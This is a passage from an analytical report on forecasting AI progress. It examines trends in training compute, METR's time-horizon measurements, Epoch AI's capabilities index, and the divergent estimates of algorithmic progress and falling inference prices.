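|---|---|---|
| Cost of a frontier training run | 3.5x | recent trend |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49x | since 2023 |
| Run length, frontier language models | 1.4x | since 2020 |
| Computing capacity of all AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5x | since 2024 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4x | 2023–2026 |
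| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3x | recent trend |

The cost of a run already includes its length, because a longer run uses more chip time. Multiplying cost growth of 3.5x a year by the 1.49x annual gain in performance per dollar gives growth in training compute of 5.2x a year, close to the 5x that Epoch AI measures directly. Dividing the 5x by growth in performance per dollar and in run length implies that investment in the cluster behind the largest run grows by about 2.4x a year.

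Chip performance per dollar rises in spurts. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A slow year can therefore be a gap between chip generations, and later growth may make up for it.

Growth in the length of training runs has a more predictable end. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and that frontier models will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, compute growth will slow from 5x a year to 3.6x unless developers add chips faster. Over ten years, the slower rate would leave compute about 1.5 orders of magnitude lower. A random walk fitted to total compute assumes that run length will keep growing indefinitely, because its drift includes past growth in run length.

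Spending is the largest component and probably the hardest to forecast. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest runs had grown by 2.4x a year since 2016 (95% interval: 2.0x to 3.1x). The current estimate of 3.5x is above that range. The choice of sample also has a large effect on the estimate. In October 2023 Epoch AI changed its 80% interval for annual growth in spending from 34–91% to 146–246%, after deciding to follow all significant runs instead of only the very largest.

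Compute budgets can change quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) found that OpenAI's total research compute grew roughly exponentially from 2018 to 2025. But OpenAI's spending plans imply slower growth from about 2028, and a statistical model of past compute cannot account for those plans.

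Total chip supply is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. Quarterly additions of computing capacity grew about 6x in 2023 and about 2.5x a year since 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report signs of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. If the largest run grows 5x a year while new capacity grows 2.5x, the run's size relative to that capacity doubles every year. Epoch AI points out that once leading developers can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, continued scaling would require faster growth in total supply.

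It is risky to assume that all shocks to total compute are equally persistent. Chip generations may cause much of the year-to-year variation, but their effects partly cancel over a decade, while the effects of a lasting change in investment accumulate.

### Which parameters the compute record determines

Of the five long-run parameters, only the drift can be estimated reasonably well from the record. Its 90% interval with the slow averages is 3.3x to 6.5x a year, assuming growth has no long-lasting dependence.

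The record provides little evidence about the persistence of growth or about curvature. Growth averaged 5.3x a year from the end of 2010 to the end of 2017 and 4.1x a year over the next eight years, a difference of 0.12 orders of magnitude a year. The standard error of that difference is 0.13 using the estimate of s from the slow averages and 0.32 using the yearly estimate. The data are therefore compatible with a lasting slowdown, no change or a mild acceleration.

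Epoch AI's analysis of frontier models suggests one structural break, a slowdown around 2018. If breaks arrive at random, one break in 15 years is compatible, at the 90% level, with average rates from one every three years to one every 300 years. The record also contains no direct information about a ceiling on compute, since growth has not yet levelled off.

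## Time horizons and capability indices as trend data

Compute is measured in arithmetic operations, a unit that did not change between 2012 and 2025, so errors in the compute record come mainly from missing information about particular AI models. Capability has no natural unit, so METR and Epoch AI each construct one by fitting a statistical model to test results. Forecasters then fit a trend to the output. If the constructed unit changes size over time, progress will seem to speed up or slow down when it has not.

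### How METR computes a time horizon

METR produces its trend in four steps.

1. METR gives each task a length. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, there are typically about four attempts per task. For 29% of the 228 tasks in version 1.1, METR lacked valid times and used an expert's estimate.
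2. Each AI model attempts every task several times, and an automatic scorer marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. If p is the chance of success on a task of length t, then log[p/(1 − p)] = β(log h − log t). The chance is 50% when t equals h, so h is the model's time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer.
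4. METR regresses the logarithm of h on the models' release dates, and the slope of that line gives the doubling time.

Release dates play no part before the fourth step, so the method does not force the time horizons to grow exponentially.

For example, with a time horizon of 12 hours (roughly METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026) and an assumed β of 0.6 (with natural logarithms), the curve gives a 98% chance of success on a one-minute task, 80% on a 1.2-hour task and 20% on a 121-hour task. The last figure is well outside the data, because none of the tasks is longer than about 30 hours. METR describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

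The curve has only two parameters, so results on very short tasks can affect the estimate for long ones. In a modelling note of March 2026, METR altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper.

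### Noise, shifts and stretches

Suppose the true logarithm of the time horizon in year t is a + bt, and the measured value is

y(t) = k + λ(a + bt) + e(t)

Here e(t) is noise in one model's score, k shifts the whole scale up or down, and λ stretches it. The measured growth rate is λb plus error from the noise.

Noise largely averages out if it is independent from model to model. METR's 95% intervals have historically extended by a factor of about two in each direction, which implies a standard deviation of 0.15 orders of magnitude. With 17 models spread evenly over seven years, the standard error of the slope is then only about 0.02 orders of magnitude a year.

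A constant shift does not change the slope. If every measured time horizon is double its true value, every forecast horizon is also doubled, and every predicted date is one doubling time too early.

Stretching the scale changes the slope of the trend, which causes an error that grows with the forecast horizon. Measuring more models on the same scale does not reduce this error. The table compares the three errors for a trend of 0.84 orders of magnitude a year (a doubling every 131 days) and leaves out shocks to progress itself.

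| Error in the measurements | Typical forecast error, one year ahead | Ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of 0.15 in each of 17 scores over seven years | 1.2x | 1.8x |
| Shift: every time horizon doubled | 2x | 2x |
| Stretch: scale 10% too long, level correct today | 1.2x | 6.9x |

Repeated attempts at the same task reduce noise less than independent attempts would. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would consist entirely of successes or entirely of failures. The actual figure is 83%. The precision of a score therefore depends mostly on the number of different tasks.

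Few of those tasks are long enough to test the newest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, so the upper bound is more than ten times the lower. Because the same few tasks determine the scores of all the strongest models, those scores share some of their error, which doesn't average out across models. Selecting record-setting models also favours those that scored well by luck, and luck probably inflates recent records more because their scores are noisier.

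### The METR doubling time since March 2025

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of frontier AI models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (Kwa et al., 2025). The best model it tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of around 50 minutes. METR added that growth might have accelerated in 2024.

Version 1.1, from January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. The table gives the doubling time under both versions, with METR's confidence intervals where it published them.

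| Models released | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Growth a year, 170 and 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days | 3.6x and 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 4.6x and 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10x and 17x |

The well-known fall in doubling time from seven months to about four comes from comparing the 196 days in the first row with the 131 days in the second. Starting in 2023 instead of 2019 accounts for 31 days of the difference when the original tasks are used, and switching to the new tasks accounts for the other 34.

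With the new tasks throughout, the whole difference comes from the choice of starting year. But that comparison is incomplete, because models from before 2023 still have their scores from the old tasks.

The starting year affects the estimated trend because AI models' time horizons grew faster after 2023 than before. The new tasks affect it by changing the measurement. GPT-5's time horizon was 16 times that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the old tasks and 59 times on the new ones, so the new tasks widened the measured gap between the same two models.

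METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and considers the larger set an improvement. It also changed the software that runs the tests, but this had a much smaller effect. The new doubling time is within the old confidence interval, but this is only mildly reassuring because the interval estimates how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two sets overlap heavily.

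In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days), or growth of 10x a year. The tasks had again changed along with the models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes additional tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks.

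The new figure lies between the January estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024, so it is not enough to show that progress accelerated during 2026. A forecaster would have to fit the same period using the same tasks, with and without the new models, to isolate the change in the AI models.

Over ten years, the seven-month doubling time implies growth of about 5.2 orders of magnitude, and the 3.6-month one implies 10.0. Noise in individual scores could not plausibly produce a difference that large.

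The published intervals also omit the error from shocks to progress. METR's interval for version 1.1 since 2023 covers the choice of tasks and the randomness of individual attempts. It corresponds to growth of 4.8x to 10.7x a year, or a standard error of about 0.09 orders of magnitude a year if it is a 95% interval. If yearly shocks had a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude, as in the earlier worked examples, they would add a standard error of 0.17 a year with three years of data, about twice METR's.

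### How task lengths and curve fitting affect the slope

METR's modelling note reports how much the 50% time horizons of recent models change under different choices.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent 50% time horizons |
|---|---|
| Removing a penalty term that METR had included by mistake | up to 20% lower |
| Fitting other reasonable curves | up to 35% lower |
| Using only tasks that are not public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, generally within 5–10% for others |
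| Capping task lengths at eight hours | 10–15% lower |
| Correcting for noise in task lengths | perhaps 30% lower, with anything from 0% to 60% possible |

These changes generally affect the newest models more than older ones, so they alter the slope as well as the level. The corrections overlap, so one can't just add them up.

Noise in task lengths is the least certain source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are therefore likely to be overestimates, because tasks whose lengths were overestimated are more likely to rank among the longest. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

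The measured time horizon grew from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, or 2.3 orders of magnitude. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 was 30% lower and the error grew steadily with task length, the measured growth rate is about 7% too high. By a rough calculation, correcting the slope would reduce a ten-year forecast by a factor of nearly four. If the true figure was 60% lower, the factor would be about 28.

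The same error has less effect on the longer record. Since 2019 the time horizon has grown by about four orders of magnitude, so a 30% error at the top changes the growth rate by about 4%. In discussing the measure's limitations, METR makes a similar argument for trusting the long-run slope. It also cites a warning from METR researcher Tom Cunningham that systematic errors in the lengths of long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress accelerated in 2025.

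An independent reanalysis supports this distinction between level and slope. METR treats the average human time for each task as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, instead allowed for failed attempts, averages of very few attempts and tasks that no human had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people shifted the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would change predicted dates by about 1.2 doubling times.

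Counting failed human attempts as evidence that a task is long raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. METR had left these attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger engineers attempted the harder tasks. If they did, the recorded lengths of those tasks are too short relative to those of the easier ones, and the true growth rate is higher than the measured one.

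A change of under 10% is small compared with the difference between METR's versions, and it hardly affects a forecast of the next year or two, but over ten years it can change the result by a factor of up to about seven.

METR's curve assumes that equal multiples of task length represent equal steps in difficulty, which Nguyen and Fithian question. They replaced log t, where t is task length, with a flexible increasing function f(log t), the same for all 26 AI models in their data, and estimated its shape. The function was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

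A model therefore needs much less extra ability to go from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. To check this, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly held out about a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Two versions of their method outperformed a METR-style curve on all 12 measures. The improvement came mostly from models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

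The straight-line trend in METR's chart may still be a fairly good measure of growth in ability, with labels in hours that are only approximately right. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After a change of units, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published time horizons.

The labels matter when someone extends the trend. Nobody has estimated f for tasks longer than about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the roughly linear relationship must continue. If each tenfold increase in length above 30 hours required twice as much extra ability as before, the time horizon would grow half as fast even if ability kept growing at the same rate. A forecast of a time horizon measured in months therefore extrapolates both how ability grows over time and how ability relates to task length.

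METR also notes that a three-year time horizon has no clear definition, because all its tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. The shape of the trend is uncertain too. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* finds four shapes that fit the data equally well but imply very different futures.

### How Epoch AI computes its capabilities index

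The ECI does not use human times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates the capability C of every AI model and the difficulty D of every benchmark together, from the equation

score = σ[α(C − D)]

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1, and α measures how sharply scores on a benchmark respond to capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it should score 88%.

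The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both. GPT-2 and GPT-5, for example, would have few useful benchmarks in common, because one hard enough to measure GPT-5 would be too hard for GPT-2.

The scores don't determine this scale's zero or unit. Adding the same number to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. The paper fixes both by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its α to 1. The published ECI uses the same approach with different units.

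On the paper's scale, frontier models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Stretching the scale uniformly would change the 0.55 but not that comparison, so it doesn't affect the forecast as long as the forecaster uses one version of the scale throughout. An uneven stretch, which makes a unit at the top represent more or less capability than a unit at the bottom, would change the shape of the trend.

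The paper converts capability into METR's time horizons using models that appear in both datasets. A straight line relates capability to the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85. Capability growth of 0.55 units a year therefore multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 each year. The paper's formula gives a doubling time of 4.1 months, although its main text gives five.

This agrees well with METR's recent estimates but is only partly independent of them. The capability trend comes from other benchmarks, but the conversion relies on METR's time horizons, so if METR's scale is stretched, the converted trend is too.

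The single number also hides differences between developers. Claude models did better than the ECI method predicted on a coding benchmark and some did worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted equation explained 81% of the variation on average. The remaining variation adds noise to a model's score, but the index may also move when a company with different strengths takes the lead.

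Errors at the top of the scale are more worrying for a forecast. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores on them lie on the flat lower part of the logistic curve, where large differences in capability barely change the score. According to the paper, its difficulty estimates for these benchmarks are probably too high.

Perfect scores cause a similar problem at the other end of the curve. A logistic curve reaches 100% only at infinite capability, so an analyst who converts scores into capability has to replace 100% with something slightly lower. If α is 1, replacing it with 99% implies a capability 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while replacing it with 99.9% implies 6.9. The original paper avoids infinite values by fitting the scores directly, but a perfect score is still only weak evidence of how far a model exceeds the benchmark.

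According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), the Bayesian version of the index from November 2026 also allows direct comparisons between AI models. Within days, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reported that the results depended on the value substituted for perfect scores. Strong recent models are the most likely to have perfect scores, so this choice could stretch the upper end of the scale, whereas raising all models equally would only shift it. Intervals from a Bayesian model don't cover this error unless the model treats the substituted value as uncertain.

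That same month Bogaart and colleagues reported a record ECI score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above the earlier trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. One score above a trend is weak evidence of faster growth, because noise or an error in the upper part of the scale could also produce it.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

A forecaster may measure a benchmark trend correctly and still be wrong about useful work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. For the same models at 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the frontier on September 1, 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, while Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes for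 OpenAI's figure and 9 minutes for Google's.

Naam took those extrapolated time horizons, which METR did not measure, from a conversion of ECI scores, so they carry the errors of both scales. The comparison also uses the 80% level, which is much more sensitive than the 50% level to tasks that no AI could complete. Naam acknowledges this objection.

Such tasks can have a large effect. Suppose 15% of workplace requests are impossible because of missing files or unclear instructions. To succeed at 80% of all requests, a model has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones. With a β of 0.6, that alone makes its 80% time horizon ten times shorter. This could explain a good part of Naam's gap. But workers also have to deal with missing files and unclear instructions, so a forecaster interested in automation should not simply exclude these requests.

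METR's description of its tasks gives other reasons to expect a gap. The tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score them. The people timed on them had little context, like new employees or contractors, and probably took longer than someone who does similar work every day. AI models did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

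The November 2026 update included tasks that require judgment. In one, AI models designed new evaluations, and according to Newsroom America, METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments worse than people did.

For a long forecast, whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. A constant 33-fold gap equals about five doublings, so if the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, workplace performance would reach any given level about a year and a half after benchmark performance. If workplace time horizons instead doubled every seven months, the gap would roughly triple every year, and the benchmark trend would be a poor guide to the next decade.

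Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal time horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. But this evidence covers only four months at one company, and the kinds of work employees give to AI may have changed during that time.

METR's follow-up studies point towards a constant gap. They found similar exponential trends in other domains, though at very different levels. For example, time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. But these studies also used benchmarks, so they can't show that workplace performance follows the same trend.

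METR also gives a reason why the gap might grow. Developers can train their models on any task that a program can score, and they do so extensively, so performance on these tasks could improve faster than performance on work that is hard to score. Designing better tests to avoid this bias is difficult, because METR would have to make automatically scored tasks more realistic than the ones developers use for training.

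## Algorithmic progress, a rate that is inferred and not observed

Analysts infer the rate of algorithmic progress from statistical models that divide gains in performance between compute and the passage of time. Their estimates range from under 2x to 60x a year. Training runs and benchmark scores have dates, so an analyst can arrange them by year and calculate a drift and shocks. Analysts can't do this for algorithmic progress, or run a unit-root test on it, because nobody publishes a yearly figure for how much compute current methods need to match a fixed AI model.

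### Effective compute

The simplest of these models combines compute and methods into one quantity:

effective compute = C × exp(a·t)

Here C is the physical compute of a training run, t is the date in years and a is the rate of algorithmic progress. If a is 1.1, a training run achieves as much as one with three times the compute would have a year earlier. The model then assumes that capability P rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute. With c for the base-10 logarithm of C, and a now in orders of magnitude a year,

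P = b + k(c + a·t)

where b is a constant and k is the number of points of capability gained per order of magnitude.

If frontier compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year, frontier capability grows by k(g + a) points a year. Data on frontier AIs alone determine only this product, so an analyst can choose almost any k and find an a that fits. Compute and time rise together so closely that their effects are hard to separate, a problem called collinearity.

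For example, Epoch AI reports that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Frontier training compute has grown 5x a year, or 0.70 orders of magnitude. Two very different splits between compute and algorithms reproduce the 14-point rise exactly. In the compute-heavy split, k is 14 and algorithms improve 2x a year (a = 0.3). In the algorithm-heavy split, k is 7 and algorithms improve 20x a year (a = 1.3).

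| Growth in training compute | Points a year, compute-heavy split | Points a year, algorithm-heavy split |
|---|---|---|
| 5x a year, as now | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 2.2x a year | 9.1 | 11.6 |
| None | 4.2 | 9.1 |

If compute keeps growing 5x a year, both splits forecast a gain of 140 points over ten years. If compute stops growing today, they forecast gains of 42 and 91 points, a difference equal to three and a half years of progress at the recent rate.

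The choice of split has an even larger effect on forecasts of effective compute. With compute growing 5x a year, effective compute rises by 10 orders of magnitude over the decade in the first split and by 20 in the second, although capability rises by the same amount in both. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies growth in hardware, investment and algorithms to get effective compute growth of about 10x a year. Converting that figure into a capability forecast requires a value of k estimated together with a.

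To choose between the splits, an analyst needs AIs that were trained with little compute for their date. An AI trained today with a hundredth of the frontier's compute should score 28 points below the frontier under the compute-heavy split but only 14 below under the other. Estimates of a therefore rely mainly on these AIs, and are imprecise if a sample contains few of them. If log compute and date have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the time coefficient is 2.3 times what it would be with no correlation, and if the correlation is 0.98, it is five times.

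These AIs can also bias the estimate, because developers differ in the quality of their methods. If developers with small budgets have worse methods than the leading companies, their AIs score lower partly because of those methods, but the regression attributes the whole shortfall to compute. That makes k too high and a too low. If small developers have unusually good methods for their budgets, the errors go the other way. Whitfill raised this objection to the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Ho acknowledged in Epoch AI's February 2026 review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the original estimate.

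### Estimates from published AI models

Ho and colleagues used a more detailed version of the model, with separate exponential trends in efficiency for the number of parameters and the amount of training data. They measured performance by how well each AI predicted standard collections of text. From data for 2012 to 2023, they estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or fell 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x).

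That interval assumes their preferred equation is right. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 specifications by how well each predicted AIs left out of the fit. The ten best together gave a similar central estimate, 7.8 months, but an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, or 256x to 1.6x a year. Predictive accuracy was little help in choosing between specifications, because some that let the benefit of extra parameters and data change over time predicted nearly as well as the preferred one.

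Excluding Transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, left about half the data. The interval for the rate of progress then included negative values, which would mean that algorithms had become less efficient.

After an update to the data, Epoch AI now gives an interval of 1.5x to 64x for the same study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2x to 6x from a 2024 study. This range matches the original interval and is much narrower than the updated one.

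*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tries to avoid the collinearity by estimating k separately. It uses families of AI models that a developer trained at several sizes with the same methods and data, so differences within a family come from compute. Only three families had enough data, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The central estimate was a 6x reduction in compute a year, but the results ranged from 1x to 50x across the families.

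Differences in k explain most of that range. If capability rises by the paper's 0.55 units a year and compute grows 4.5x a year, the k from Llama 2 (0.20 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute) implies that algorithms improve 3.5x a year. The k from Llama 3.1 (0.12) implies 22x. The paper estimates 4x for Llama 2 and 20x for Llama 3.1. It treats the Llama 3.1 result as suspicious but finds no strong reason to exclude it.

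*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate, 16x to 60x a year for 2023 to 2025. It fits a line through AIs that each reached a given capability with less compute than any before them. This selection favours AIs whose compute estimates are too low. If the estimate for the last AI in a two-year series is three times too low, the annual rate comes out 1.7 times too high.

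Over shorter periods, such comparisons can imply absurd annual rates. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold efficiency gain every month would compound to a 244-million-fold gain over a year.

A catch-up rate also includes distillation, in which developers train a small AI on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Counting the larger model's training compute eliminates the saving. A developer trying to go beyond the frontier has no larger model to copy, so a catch-up rate probably overstates the gain from better methods.

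### Gains that grow with compute

The basic model assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by training small models with and without particular improvements. Most of the changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their savings also overlapped. Together they reduced compute by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the main type of language network before the Transformer, while multiplying the individual savings would have given 21.7.

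The switch from LSTMs to Transformers was different because the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level.

Such an innovation can look like continual progress. Suppose the part of the prediction error that training can remove is proportional to C^(−p) with the old method and to C^(−q) with the new one, where C is compute and q is larger than p. To match a new-method run with compute C, the old method needs compute proportional to C^(q/p). The new method therefore reduces the compute needed by a factor proportional to C^(q/p − 1). If C grows exponentially, so does this factor, even if nobody invents anything further.

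Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the compute saving relative to LSTMs scales as C^0.35, where C is compute, so it grows by 63% a year when compute grows at its historical rate of 4.1x a year. They then measured the same series of AIs against an ordinary Transformer. The newer AIs use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the network at a time and roughly halves the compute needed at any scale. Relative to the ordinary Transformer, the saving therefore stays at a factor of about two as compute grows, and algorithmic progress is zero.

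Along the compute frontier, a·t and 0.35c both rise in a straight line over time, so they fit equally well. They diverge when compute growth slows, because only a·t keeps rising at the old rate. In the extreme case where all algorithmic gains come from scale, the 14 points a year in the earlier example would fall to zero once compute stopped growing.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their results to 2023 compute levels and account for a total compute saving of 3,360x since 2012, or 2.1x a year. Two innovations, the Transformer and a better balance between parameters and training data, make up 88% of this saving on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues had extrapolated their trend to a saving of about 22,000x, although they did not directly observe a saving of even 10,000x. The difference between the two totals, a factor of 6.5, is unexplained.

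Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute beyond the experiments. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slopes by 25%, the two innovations still accounted for most of the total, but the exact savings are sensitive to that difference. The experiments are good evidence that some gains depend on scale, but much weaker evidence for the figure of 2.1x.

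In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach, estimating the best scores achievable with a given amount of pre-training compute and checking whether later AIs exceeded them. These limits hardly moved on four of six benchmarks but kept rising on mathematical reasoning. If *a* were large and the same for every task, the limits should have risen on all six, unless scores were already close to a ceiling.

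### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Evidence | Reduction in compute a year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1.8x–6.3x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, updated data | same method | 3x | 1.5x–64x (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | combined benchmark scores and Llama families | 6x | 1x–50x across families |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | statistical model | 3x | 2x–40x (95%) |
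| Gundlach and colleagues | small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1x | none |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | AIs with record-low compute, 2023–2025 | 16x–60x | 2x–200x (80%), for an overall guess of 20x |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | judgement from the available evidence | 10x | 2x–50x (80%) |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an algorithm. The study by Ho and colleagues covers only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Epoch AI's guess of 10x also includes post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. There is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a trend for that stage alone.

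Better training data may account for more of the gain than better algorithms. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) bases this argument partly on how much developers spend on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, two data-labeling companies, each had revenue of around $1 billion. The essay also suggests that the older Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure internet forum posts than the newer Qwen3, because developers now select data for skills that people value and test. Some measured progress therefore reflects a better match between training data and benchmarks.

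*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach's follow-up to the experiments, estimates algorithmic progress at about 1.6x a year with data and model size held fixed. If the total rate were 3x, data and everything else would account for about 1.9x a year.

Some estimates agree more closely than their methods would suggest. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, and questions whether they measure the same thing. One comes from text prediction, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one comes from the price of using AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the similarity of estimates for training and inference (running a trained AI) as a reason to pool them. It also includes a nine-month estimate for image classification, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.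 Most of the estimates above fall within that wide interval, so the agreement is weak support for any particular rate.

### What falling prices measure

Prices are easier to observe than training compute, and they can be followed over time for a fixed level of performance. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks. That price fell by 47% a quarter, or by a factor of 13 a year. The annual factor was 7 to 10 on game-based puzzles and 16 to 19 on mathematics.

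The 13x figure is not a rate of algorithmic progress. Dividing it by the 1.49x annual gain in chip performance per dollar leaves about 8.7x, which still includes changes in profit margins, changes in how well companies use their chips, and the use of smaller, distilled AIs. It also concerns the cost of running an AI, which can fall while the cost of training one rises, for example when a developer trains a small AI for longer to make it cheap to run.

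*The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to remove some of these influences. It finds that the price of a given level of performance falls 5x to 10x a year. It then considers only open models, which any company can offer, to limit the effect of market power, and divides by the fall in hardware prices. This leaves about 3x a year for algorithmic progress.

Different ways of measuring prices give very different results. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built an index from 21,024 posted prices, adjusted for quality using benchmark scores. The index fell by a factor of 2.1 a year (0.73 log points) over 2025 to 2026. When Zhu tracked the same AI models over time without the quality adjustment, prices fell by a factor of only 1.1. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more text per task. Part of the gap between Zhu's 2.1x and Roodman and Bye's 13x probably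 arises because Zhu estimates prices across the market, while they follow the cheapest option.

Zhu's index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Removing benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data left the ranking of AI models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but changed the rate of price decline by 0.49 log points a year, which is two thirds of the original rate. As with the capability scales, a reliable ranking does not guarantee that the distances between scores are reliable.

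### Whether the rate is constant

The factor exp(a·t) implies a constant rate of progress. Ho and colleagues tested this by letting the rate differ before and after a cutoff year, for cutoffs from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and warned that the test had too little statistical power to rule out smaller changes.

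The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that algorithmic progress is uneven. If the Transformer produced most of the gain since 2012, the average rate depends heavily on one invention, and progress could be much slower in a decade without a comparable one. An average taken over a period that happened to contain two such inventions would also be misleading.

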